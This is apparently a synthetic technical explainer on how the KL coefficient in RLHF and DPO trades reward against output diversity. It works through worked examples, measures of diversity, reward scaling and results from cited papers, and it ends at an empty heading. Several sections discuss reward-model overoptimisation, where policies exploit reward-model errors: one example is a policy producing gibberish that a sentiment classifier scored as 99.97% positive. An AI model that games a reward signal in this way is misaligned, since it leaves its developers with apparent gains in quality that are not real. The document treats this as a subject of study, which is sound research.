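# The KL coefficient in preference optimisation: how it trades alignment strength against distributional sharpness

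## What the KL coefficient does to a model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and sampling from the model draws responses at those rates. Preference optimisation is a late stage of training that shifts the probabilities towards responses people like. Most versions also include a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the model it started from. The KL coefficient, usually written β, is the weight of that penalty. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

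Developers choose the KL coefficient, β, before training, and it controls two things they would often rather control separately. A small β lets preferences change the model a lot, so the model does better with raters, but it can also concentrate probability on a few responses, so that ten requests for a story opening produce ten versions of the same one. The size of this second effect depends on the rewards and the starting probabilities, and a short calculation gives the exact relation.

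### From preference pairs to a reward

The raw material is preference pairs. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response y has a hidden score r(y), the reward, and that

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

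When two responses have equal scores, each gets 50% of the votes. A gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring response 55%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. These percentages depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses. The reward model is a network, often built from the language model itself, that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) across the dataset. The developers then train the policy, the language model they want to improve, to produce responses with high reward. They also keep a frozen reference model, which is normally the policy's starting point, a model already trained on example responses through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

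### The objective and its optimum

Take one prompt, and write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y and ref(y) for the reference model's. The policy should make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL, where KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/ref(y)).

KL is a sum over all responses. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere and large when the policy puts a lot of probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, which guards against overoptimisation (a rising reward score with no rise in true quality). It also keeps the responses from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer, though this second reason holds only in part.

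The best possible policy has a closed form, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

Σ π(y) [log(π(y)/ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by whatever total Z makes the results add up to 1:

target(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

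With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between π and the target, minus log Z. The policy does not affect log Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the target itself. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that the reference model acts as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) acts as the evidence that updates it.

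Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9. B has a slightly higher reward than A, but A is more likely under the reference model. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by e raised to the reward gives 0.5 × e^1.0 = 1.36, 0.3 × e^1.2 = 1.00 and 0.2 × e^0.9 = 0.49. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.85, gives the probabilities in the second row of the table. The second-to-last column shows entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is zero when one response has all the probability and 1.10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) when the three responses are equally likely.

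| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | Entropy | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.040 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 1.053 | 1.02 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 1.156 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | about 0 | about 1 | about 0 | 1.200 | about 0 | 1.20 |

At β = 1 the model keeps nearly all its variety and barely improves. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the reward by 0.10 and reduces entropy by 0.44 nats. Lowering it again to 0.01 raises the reward by only another 0.04 and removes the remaining 0.59 nats. The reward cannot exceed 1.2, the score of the best response, so the last gains in alignment strength reduce variety the most. At β = 0.01 the model would produce A about once in 290 million samples, though A is nearly as good as B.

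### The log-odds identity

The normalising total Z makes the formula awkward to read. It disappears on dividing one response's probability by another's, and taking logarithms leaves

log(target(B)/target(A)) = log(ref(B)/ref(A)) + (r(B) − r(A))/β.

The log-odds between two responses equal their log-odds under the reference model plus the reward gap divided by β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base most of their analysis in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this identity.

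A reward gap between two responses adds gap/β to their log-odds, so it multiplies their odds by e^(gap/β). B's reward is 0.2 higher than A's, so at β = 1 the odds of B over A are multiplied by e^0.2, or 1.22. At β = 0.1 the factor is e^2, about 7.4, which raises the odds from 0.6 to 4.4. At β = 0.01 it is e^20, nearly 500 million. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used setting. If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one more than 10^43 times as probable as the other.

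Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of 0.2 means that raters prefer B in 55% of comparisons, or at odds of 1.22 to 1. The target policy raises those odds to the power 1/β. The strength of the raters' preference therefore carries over unchanged only at β = 1, and any smaller β exaggerates it.

When two responses have the same reward, the second term of the identity is zero, so their odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. If A also scores 1.2 in the example, A and B keep their ratio of 5 to 3 at β = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Lowering β still drives C's probability towards zero, but A and B approach 0.625 and 0.375, and the entropy approaches 0.66 nats, whereas in the original example it fell to zero. A small β therefore reduces a model to one answer only when that answer has a higher reward than all the others, though any margin is enough. A drawback of these fixed odds is that no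 choice of β will raise a good but unlikely response relative to an equally good and likely one.

Lowering β can flatten the policy before sharpening it, because the reference model and the reward may favour different responses and partly cancel out. In the original example, A and B become equally likely at β ≈ 0.39. If a more lopsided reference model gives 0.9 to one response and 0.1 to another that scores 0.2 higher, both probabilities approach one half and entropy rises as β falls to about 0.09. Below that, the policy sharpens again, this time around the higher-scoring response. GX-Chen and colleagues accordingly describe β as a knob for choosing between likelier responses and better-scoring ones.

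With no KL penalty, the policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods. Elsewhere, the same survey lists mode collapse, where nearly all samples are the same response or close variants, as a result of overly strong KL penalties. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a very strong penalty makes the policy match the reference model. The policy would then be collapsed only if the reference model already was.

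This analysis describes the optimum. A real training run starts at the reference model and stops after a limited number of steps, perhaps well short of the optimum, and the network adjusts the probabilities for many prompts at once. The identity gives the direction of the pull and its size at the optimum, but how much of it a given run realises has to be measured.

### Direct preference optimisation

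Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning, yet it aims at the same target. Rafailov and colleagues got there by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z.

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can do for a language model. But Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains depends on nothing but the policy and the reference model. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

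−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/ref(y_l))),

averaged over the dataset of pairs. It is the reward model's loss with the policy standing in for the reward model.

The example shows why the two approaches give the same result. Raters prefer B to A 55% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.2. The loss is smallest when β times the policy's shift in log-odds from the reference model equals 0.2. At β = 0.1 the shift must therefore be 2, which raises the odds of B over A from 0.6 to 4.4, as before. A smaller β requires a larger shift to fit the same preferences.

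The agreement holds when the preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the data cover the responses that matter. It also concerns only the optimal solution, not the training that leads there. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL constraint in DPO applies only at the optimal solution, whereas RLHF penalises the policy's distance from the reference model at every step. DPO has no separate penalty term to restrain the policy before it reaches the optimum.

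### Measuring sharpness

Entropy is easy to compute for three responses, but a language model has far too many possible responses to enumerate, so researchers measure sharpness from samples. They use several measures, which do not always change in the same direction.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measures the entropy of the model's probability distribution over the first generated token (a token is a word or piece of a word). That distribution depends on the prompt and not on any earlier sampled tokens, which allows a clean comparison between training methods, but the measure covers only one token. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates token-level variety from the variety of whole outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

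Another measure is the collision probability, the chance that two samples match, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) define in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* as the sum of the squared probabilities. One divided by this gives an effective number of choices. The reference model in the example has a collision probability of 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 equally likely responses. At β = 0.1 the figures are 0.66 and 1.5, and at β = 0.01 both are 1. For long responses, which almost never match word for word, Skobelev and colleagues replace exact matching with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

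They also prove that the collision probabilities of two distributions differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. If a policy is within 0.01 nats of its reference model, two independent samples from it are therefore at most 0.1 more likely to match than two from the reference. But at 1 nat the bound excludes nothing, and 200-token responses reach that divergence with an average drift of 0.005 nats per token.

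Most experiments compare the texts themselves:

- **Distinct n-grams** count the different runs of one to five words in a set of samples. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, use a version that corrects for the advantage short outputs would otherwise have.
- **Embedding distance** comes from a second network that turns each response into a vector, such that texts with similar meaning get similar vectors. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs.
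- **The number of semantic clusters** is how many groups the samples fall into once near-equivalent ones count as the same. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) draws ten samples per question and also reports how often all ten land in one cluster. *NoveltyBench* (2025) trained a classifier on human judgements to draw the line, and counts two responses as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other.
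- **Pass@k**, for questions with checkable answers, is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct.

Pass@k works as a measure of variety because a model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from extra attempts. Suppose that C, the response with the lowest reward, is the only correct one. Sixteen samples from the reference model would include C 97% of the time. At β = 0.1 that falls to 35%, and at β = 0.01 to practically zero. But pass@k depends on accuracy as well as variety, so *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also counts how many different answers a model gives, right or wrong.

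The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about output diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through training. On creative-writing prompts, the reasoning model's adjusted n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model was using more varied wording to write stories that had grown more alike.

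Unlike many papers, theirs also separates real narrowing from the harmless loss of variety that occurs when a model stops giving wrong answers. They compute embedding distance over all samples and again over only the correct ones, and treat a drop in the second as real narrowing. Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the lost variety on a test of following precise instructions and 38% on a set of short programming problems.

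Variety can be measured within one prompt or across prompts. Kirk and colleagues took 16 samples for each of 500 prompts. Their per-input score is the variety within each set of 16, averaged over prompts. Their cross-input score takes one sample from each prompt and measures the variety of the resulting 500 texts. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question, but different answers to different questions, scores zero on per-input variety and may score very well on cross-input variety. The target formula applies to each prompt separately, so it predicts how β affects per-input variety. Whether answers to different prompts take on the same tone and layout depends on what the reward favours in general, and the effect shows up in cross-input variety.

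### Why β values from different papers do not compare

A β of 0.1 in one paper can hold a model less tightly to its reference model than a β of 0.01 in another, because the coefficient's effective scale depends on choices that papers often leave to an appendix.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Only the ratio r/β appears in the target, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, fixed the scale by normalising the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's samples. In the three-response example, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.11, so normalising them in this way makes the differences between them about nine times as large. β = 1 then gives nearly the same policy that β = 0.1 gave without normalisation.

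Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method common in training for mathematics and code, normalises rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation (*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, 2026). If rewards are 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, and half the group is correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the gap between right and wrong becomes 2. If only one response in a hundred is correct, the gap becomes about 10. The KL term doesn't change, so the same β acts about five times more weakly on the harder prompt. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) derives how far the optimal policy moves with and without this normalisation. With raw rewards and a pass rate of p, the leading term of the KL divergence is p(1 − p)/(2β²), which shrinks towards zero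 for very hard and very easy questions. With normalised rewards, it is 1/(2β²) for every question. These approximations are good only when β is large.

Implementations also differ in whether they sum the KL over tokens or average it. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the KL in the objective is a sum too, and Lambert's example code computes it that way. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, also subtracted a sum from the reward over long code-repair sessions, but they measured the KL to a teacher model that had been shown hints. Some training code subtracts the average per token instead. If a 500-token response drifts by 0.01 nats at each token, the sum is 5 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.5 at β = 0.1. The average is 0.01 nats, which lowers it by 0.001. GRPO's published formula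 also divides by length, but it divides both the reward term and the KL term, so the balance between them within a response does not change.

The penalty's effect also depends on whether it is subtracted from the reward or added to the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared common ways of estimating KL from samples in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The simplest estimator is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for each sampled token. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the network). If it is instead placed in the loss function and differentiated, its average gradient is exactly zero, so at any β it adds noise without pulling the model towards the reference model. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, three of the four values of β they tried made training unstable. GRPO uses a different estimator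 in the loss, which trains stably but does not follow the gradient of the KL in the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues note that it may amount to penalising the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's.

Length normalisation is the main source of confusion when comparing β values in DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), which document two families of open models, both use β = 5, about fifty times the typical value in ordinary DPO of about 0.1. Their loss divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so for a 500-token response the multiplier on the summed log-ratio is 5/500, or 0.01. The two settings are equivalent at 50 tokens, and for longer responses the length-normalised setting gives the weaker penalty.

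SimPO, a relative of DPO, also averages over tokens, but it has no reference model. Its β is therefore not a KL coefficient, though it sits in the same place in the formula. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched β values from 0.01 to 0.3 for DPO and from 0.3 to 3 for SimPO. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) used 0.1 for DPO and its other variants, but found that SimPO's performance collapsed with that value over three epochs (passes through the data), so it went back to 2.5 and a single epoch for SimPO.

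## Setting the coefficient when training against a reward model

The same β can let one model move further from its reference model than another, so an OpenAI team in 2019 sometimes chose a target KL in nats and used a feedback rule to adjust β to keep the model near that target. Later teams mostly went back to a fixed β, which they chose by trying a few values and comparing the results.

### A target KL in place of a fixed β

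*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on four tasks. Two were summarisation tasks. In the other two, the model continued a passage of fiction for 24 tokens, and raters picked the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy, updates the policy on them, and limits the size of each update.

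Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the continuation tasks the team therefore set a target KL and adjusted β during training:

error = (KL − target)/target, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the policy has reached 14, and β is 0.1. The raw error is 0.4, which the clip cuts to 0.2, so β rises to 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.102. If the policy were at 9 nats instead, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall to 0.099. The 0.1 in the second line is the gain, and together with the clip it limits each change to 2%. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 steps, which is slow, but a continuation run had about 2,000 batches.

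The KL targets were 10 nats for happy text and 6 for descriptive text. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the trained policy is about 22,000 times as likely under that policy as under the reference model. Raters preferred the trained models' continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happy text and 86% for descriptive text. Setting a target also keeps the scale of the rewards from affecting the result. If the rewards double, the controller eventually doubles β, and the policy ends up the same.

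The penalty had three purposes in this work. It guarded against the reward model's errors, acted as an entropy bonus (a reward for variety), and kept the text coherent and on topic, which raters judging style had not been asked to check. Without it, a model trained on a sentiment classifier's score produced the same line of gibberish for every prompt shown, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive on average. When the team replaced the penalty with a plain entropy bonus, the lines varied slightly but were still gibberish. An entropy bonus alone doesn't keep a model near sensible text, because there are far more ways to write nonsense than sense.

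The reference model in these experiments was sharper than an ordinary language model because, before reinforcement learning began, the team divided its logits (the raw scores that become token probabilities) by 0.7, or by 0.5 for news summaries. Dividing by a number below 1 moves probability towards the most likely tokens. The KL penalty then kept the policy close to a distribution that had already lost some variety.

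*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reused the controller with a gain of 0.2, which lets β change by up to 4% per step. A controller can also react too late. In a PPO run reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), β started at 0.05 and the reward began to drop partway through training. The paper's explanation is that the policy had already moved far from its starting point, so the KL term grew until it outweighed the reward.

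### Fixed coefficients in summarisation, InstructGPT and open code

For summaries, the 2019 team used a fixed β of 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) continued the Reddit work with larger models and used 0.05 for both main runs, at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on example summaries.

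In the usual PPO implementation, the reward model's score is added once, at the last token, while the penalty applies at every token. The penalty for each token is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. With β = 0.05, a token whose probability has doubled is penalised by 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. Summaries in the 2020 work ran to at most 48 tokens, and one in which every token had doubled in probability would lose about 1.7 points of reward. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of 1.7 means that raters choose the better of two summaries about 84% of the time, so the penalty was substantial during training. At the optimum, though, β = 0.05 still lets a 55% preference for one summary over another multiply the reference model's odds between them by e^4, or about 55.

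*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, provides a more direct test by plotting human quality ratings against the KL coefficient, β. Ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and at 2. The team found it important to tune β even though the training mix also contained ordinary pretraining text, which might have been expected to partly replace the penalty.

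Open projects have stayed in the same range. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tried 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05 and settled on 0.05. With reward models of 70 billion parameters, 0.0325 worked better, but runs with smaller reward models gained nothing from lowering the coefficient. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) reports only a minimal search, which ended at 0.02 and 0.03 because those values gave some improvement on a separate reward model that stood in for true quality. The 2025 experiments described further on used the default of 0.05 from TRL, a widely used open library. Lambert's example code leaves β for the user to set. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a KL penalty as typical for RLHF.

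These numbers are weak evidence of a consensus. The reward scales differ, most of the searches covered only a few values, and some teams probably started from 0.05 because an earlier team had used it.

### Overoptimisation

The textbook's reason for the penalty is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, mostly between responses from models close to the reference model. As the policy moves away from the reference model, it produces text unlike anything in that set, and the reward model will mistakenly give some of it high scores. Training reinforces this text because it earns high reward, and a small β lets the policy move far enough from the reference model to produce it.

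Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies against an earlier version of their reward model at a range of β values, then asking labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers' actual preference for them fell while the preference predicted by the reward model rose, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. One policy had a KL of 250 nats from the supervised model. For a 48-token summary, that is over 5 nats per token, which means the policy gave its chosen tokens, on average, more than 150 times the probability that the supervised model did.

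Human labels are too expensive to map this curve in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and tracked its scores under both the proxy and the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that experimenters generally make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate how human preferences exceed what a finite network can capture.

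The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with

gold score = d × (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) They also studied best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. There the fit was d × (a − b d), with different constants. They chose this second formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then held up at n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

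The gold score in the first formula peaks at log d = a/b − 1, so a small change in a/b moves the peak a long way. If a/b is 2.5, the peak is at 20 nats. If b is one sixth smaller, a/b is 3 and the peak is at 55 nats. Gao and colleagues found that b shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger, while a hardly changes. A policy can therefore be optimised much further against a bigger reward model before quality drops. This fits the finding in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that a smaller β helped only with the 70-billion-parameter reward models. Policy size mattered much less in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than a smaller one, but peaked at almost the same KL.

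More data helped too, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Collecting new labels as the policy changes can also help. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final gold score by b × d × log k. The 2019 team had similarly retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, which seemed to help with summaries but not with the style tasks. Better reward models make a smaller β safer, at least for true quality.

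### Whether the penalty is more than early stopping

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in nearly all the reinforcement learning runs in their overoptimisation study. They based this choice on one experiment in which they varied the coefficient, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, a penalised policy had the same gold score as an unpenalised one, whatever the coefficient. A larger penalty made the run level off sooner, at a lower KL, and the researchers describe its effect on the gold score as akin to early stopping.

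Penalised policies did score higher on the proxy at a given KL, so the gap between apparent and true quality was wider. The optimum of the penalised objective has the highest expected reward, according to the reward model, of all policies at the same KL. A penalty should therefore yield more proxy reward per nat, but the extra reward need not reflect higher true quality.

InstructGPT's poor human ratings at a coefficient of zero do not contradict this, because a run with no penalty and no well-timed stop can go past the peak in true quality. So can a run with too small a penalty. According to Gao and colleagues, a developer who stops at the right KL gets the same true quality with or without a penalty. In practice, a penalised run settles by itself, whereas early stopping needs someone to choose when to stop. Both need an outside measure of quality to locate the peak.

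This result may not generalise far. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings, and they had seen some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows the growth of the KL from the initial policy. The researchers do not know why this limit appears to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and other algorithms may lack it. The experiment also compared only quality. Two policies with equal KL and equal gold scores can still differ in sharpness, so the experiment does not show whether stopping early preserves as much variety as a penalty does.

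### Does a smaller coefficient give a higher reward?

If training reaches the optimum, reducing β never lowers the expected reward, as scored by the reward model. As 1/β increases, the expected reward of the target policy rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under that policy, and a variance is never negative. Actual training runs do not always behave this way.

Instability is one reason. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, used PPO to train question-answering models based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Across their hyperparameter sweeps, 37% of RLHF runs diverged with exploding loss, and the reward increased over training in only 15%. They spent months and hundreds of runs tuning mainly the batch size, learning rate and KL coefficient, but RLHF starting from the base LLaMA model still did not significantly improve the reward. In a set-up like this, whether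 a run learns at all can matter more than what it could achieve at its optimum.

PPO can also train well without a KL penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, PPO with no KL control ended with a higher reward than the paper's own regularised method, but also with a much larger KL.

Even a stable run may stop well short of the optimum. The 2019 team estimated the best achievable reward at each KL for their sentiment classifier by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training episodes, the length of their main runs, the policies' rewards were still significantly below this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap. Two runs with the same β can therefore reach different rewards if their lengths differ. Comparing coefficients at a fixed length partly measures how quickly each run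 learns.

In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) varied the coefficient under PPO and an algorithm they call KLQ. KLQ learns a value for each possible next token. This value equals β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a baseline for the text so far, so updating the values also updates the policy. The log-ratio is the one DPO uses as a reward, applied to single tokens. The KL penalty is built into the method instead of being subtracted from the reward.

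Brown and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries and on dialogue, then plotted final reward against final KL for a range of coefficients. The two algorithms gave very similar curves. Neither curve rose steadily, and some policies further from the reference model scored lower than closer ones. Brown and colleagues attributed this to noise in training. If they are right, the effect of a moderate change in β was no bigger than the variation between runs. Each run took about five hours on four GPUs, which limited how many they could repeat.

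GPT-4o mini also judged KLQ's responses against PPO's at each coefficient. KLQ won more often at every value tested, with the largest margins on summaries at the higher coefficients. The margins are uncertain because the judge saw only 32 prompts per dataset, with each pair of responses shown in both orders. Both algorithms used the same coefficient in each comparison, so the win rates do not show which coefficient produced the best responses. They do suggest that two policies with similar reward and KL can differ in ways a judge notices.

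A smaller β therefore permits a higher score from the reward model, but a run's stability and length affect whether it reaches that score. Whether people prefer the result depends on how far the reward model can be trusted.

### What the teams looked at when choosing

OpenAI's teams relied most on human judgement. The 2020 and 2022 teams used it to compare coefficients, and the 2019 team printed samples so that readers could judge quality. Later groups relied more on the reward model's score, a gold reward model or an AI judge, and many also tracked KL. The groups rarely considered the variety of outputs, although the 2019 and 2020 teams had both said the penalty serves partly as an entropy bonus, and Stiennon and colleagues added that it deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode.

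Their final evaluation could not have detected such a collapse. They sampled every model at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token, because very low temperatures gave better summaries. Each model therefore produced only one summary per post, and a policy that had put all its probability on that summary would get the same win rate as one that had kept a hundred good alternatives. Any test in which raters see a single response to each prompt has the same limitation, even at higher temperatures, because repetition is visible only across several responses to the same prompt.

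A KL target of 10 nats specifies how far the policy moves from the reference model, but not how sharp it becomes. In the three-response example, β = 0.1 produced a policy 0.54 nats from the reference model with an entropy of 0.59. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.965 and splits the rest between B and C in their original proportions is also 0.54 nats away, but its entropy is only 0.18. The first policy moved probability from the reference model's favourite response to a different one, while the second made the existing favourite even more likely.

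Mukobi and colleagues are the exception, because they report a measure of variety alongside the reward when comparing coefficients, though for their own method, SuperHF, and not for PPO. SuperHF samples a batch of responses, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains on it with an ordinary supervised loss plus a KL penalty. They measured variety by computing METEOR scores between pairs of responses. METEOR was designed to check how closely a machine translation matches a reference translation, so a high score here means that two responses are similar.

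With β = 0, SuperHF reached its highest reward, but its responses became very similar to one another. With β = 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the responses stayed almost as varied as the base model's. SuperHF also tested values of β from 0 to 0.5 with five random seeds, starting from both the base model and an instruction-tuned model. With the instruction-tuned model, a wider range of β gave both high reward and varied responses, so the exact value mattered less.

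This trade-off is much better than the three-response example would suggest, but SuperHF penalises the forward KL, averaged over the reference model's outputs. That penalty is large when the model drops any response that the reference model gives often, whereas the usual penalty discourages this less strongly. The pairs compared for METEOR similarity also came from the same dataset but did not have to answer the same prompt. The measure would therefore detect a model that attaches the same apology to everything, which Mukobi and colleagues saw in some of their models, but it could miss one that has a single fixed answer to each question.

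## Setting the coefficient in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate KL penalty, so its β appears only inside the loss, −log σ(βM), where M measures how far training has shifted the log-odds between the two responses in a pair:

M = log(π(y_w)/ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/ref(y_l)).

As before, y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. M starts at zero because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO. In DPO, the sharpness of the final model depends on β, the learning rate, the length of training and the number of labels per pair.

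### β in the gradient

For each pair, gradient descent changes the network in the direction

β × σ(−βM) × [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The bracket makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front is the pair's weight. It shrinks as M grows, so training concentrates on pairs the policy has not yet learned. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

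If raters prefer one response 90% of the time, βM must reach log 9, or 2.2. At β = 0.1, M must reach 22 nats, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 3.5 billion. At β = 0.01, M must reach 220 nats, which multiplies the odds by a 96-digit number. These numbers look less extreme per token. If each response has 200 tokens and the shift spreads evenly over all 400, then 22 nats makes each token in the preferred response about 6% more likely, and 220 nats makes each one 73% more likely.

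The table gives a pair's weight, β × σ(−βM), at several values of M.

| M (nats) | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 22 | 0.010 | 0.0045 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |
| 220 | about 0 | 0.0010 |

At the start, a pair's push on the policy is ten times as strong with β = 0.1 as with β = 0.01. Once the margin M passes about 31 nats, the push is stronger with β = 0.01. By then the push with β = 0.1 has fallen to a small fraction of its starting strength, while the push with β = 0.01 is nearly as strong as it was at the start. Raising β strengthens the push until βM reaches about 1.28, where the policy implies a 78% preference, and weakens it beyond that point.

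Two sources describe β in opposite ways. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of its training service, calls a higher β more conservative. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, warns that a high β amplifies updates and causes drift from the reference model. The guide's description fits the optimum, where a higher β means a smaller shift. Chai's fits the early steps of plain gradient descent, where β multiplies the gradient. But DPO training normally uses optimisers such as RMSprop or AdamW, which divide each step by a running average of the gradient's recent size, so this constant factor mostly cancels. β still controls how quickly the weight on a preference pair declines as the log-probability margin between its two responses grows relative to the reference model. At 22 nats, the weight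 has lost 80% of its starting value if β = 0.1, but only 11% if β = 0.01.

### When each pair has only one label

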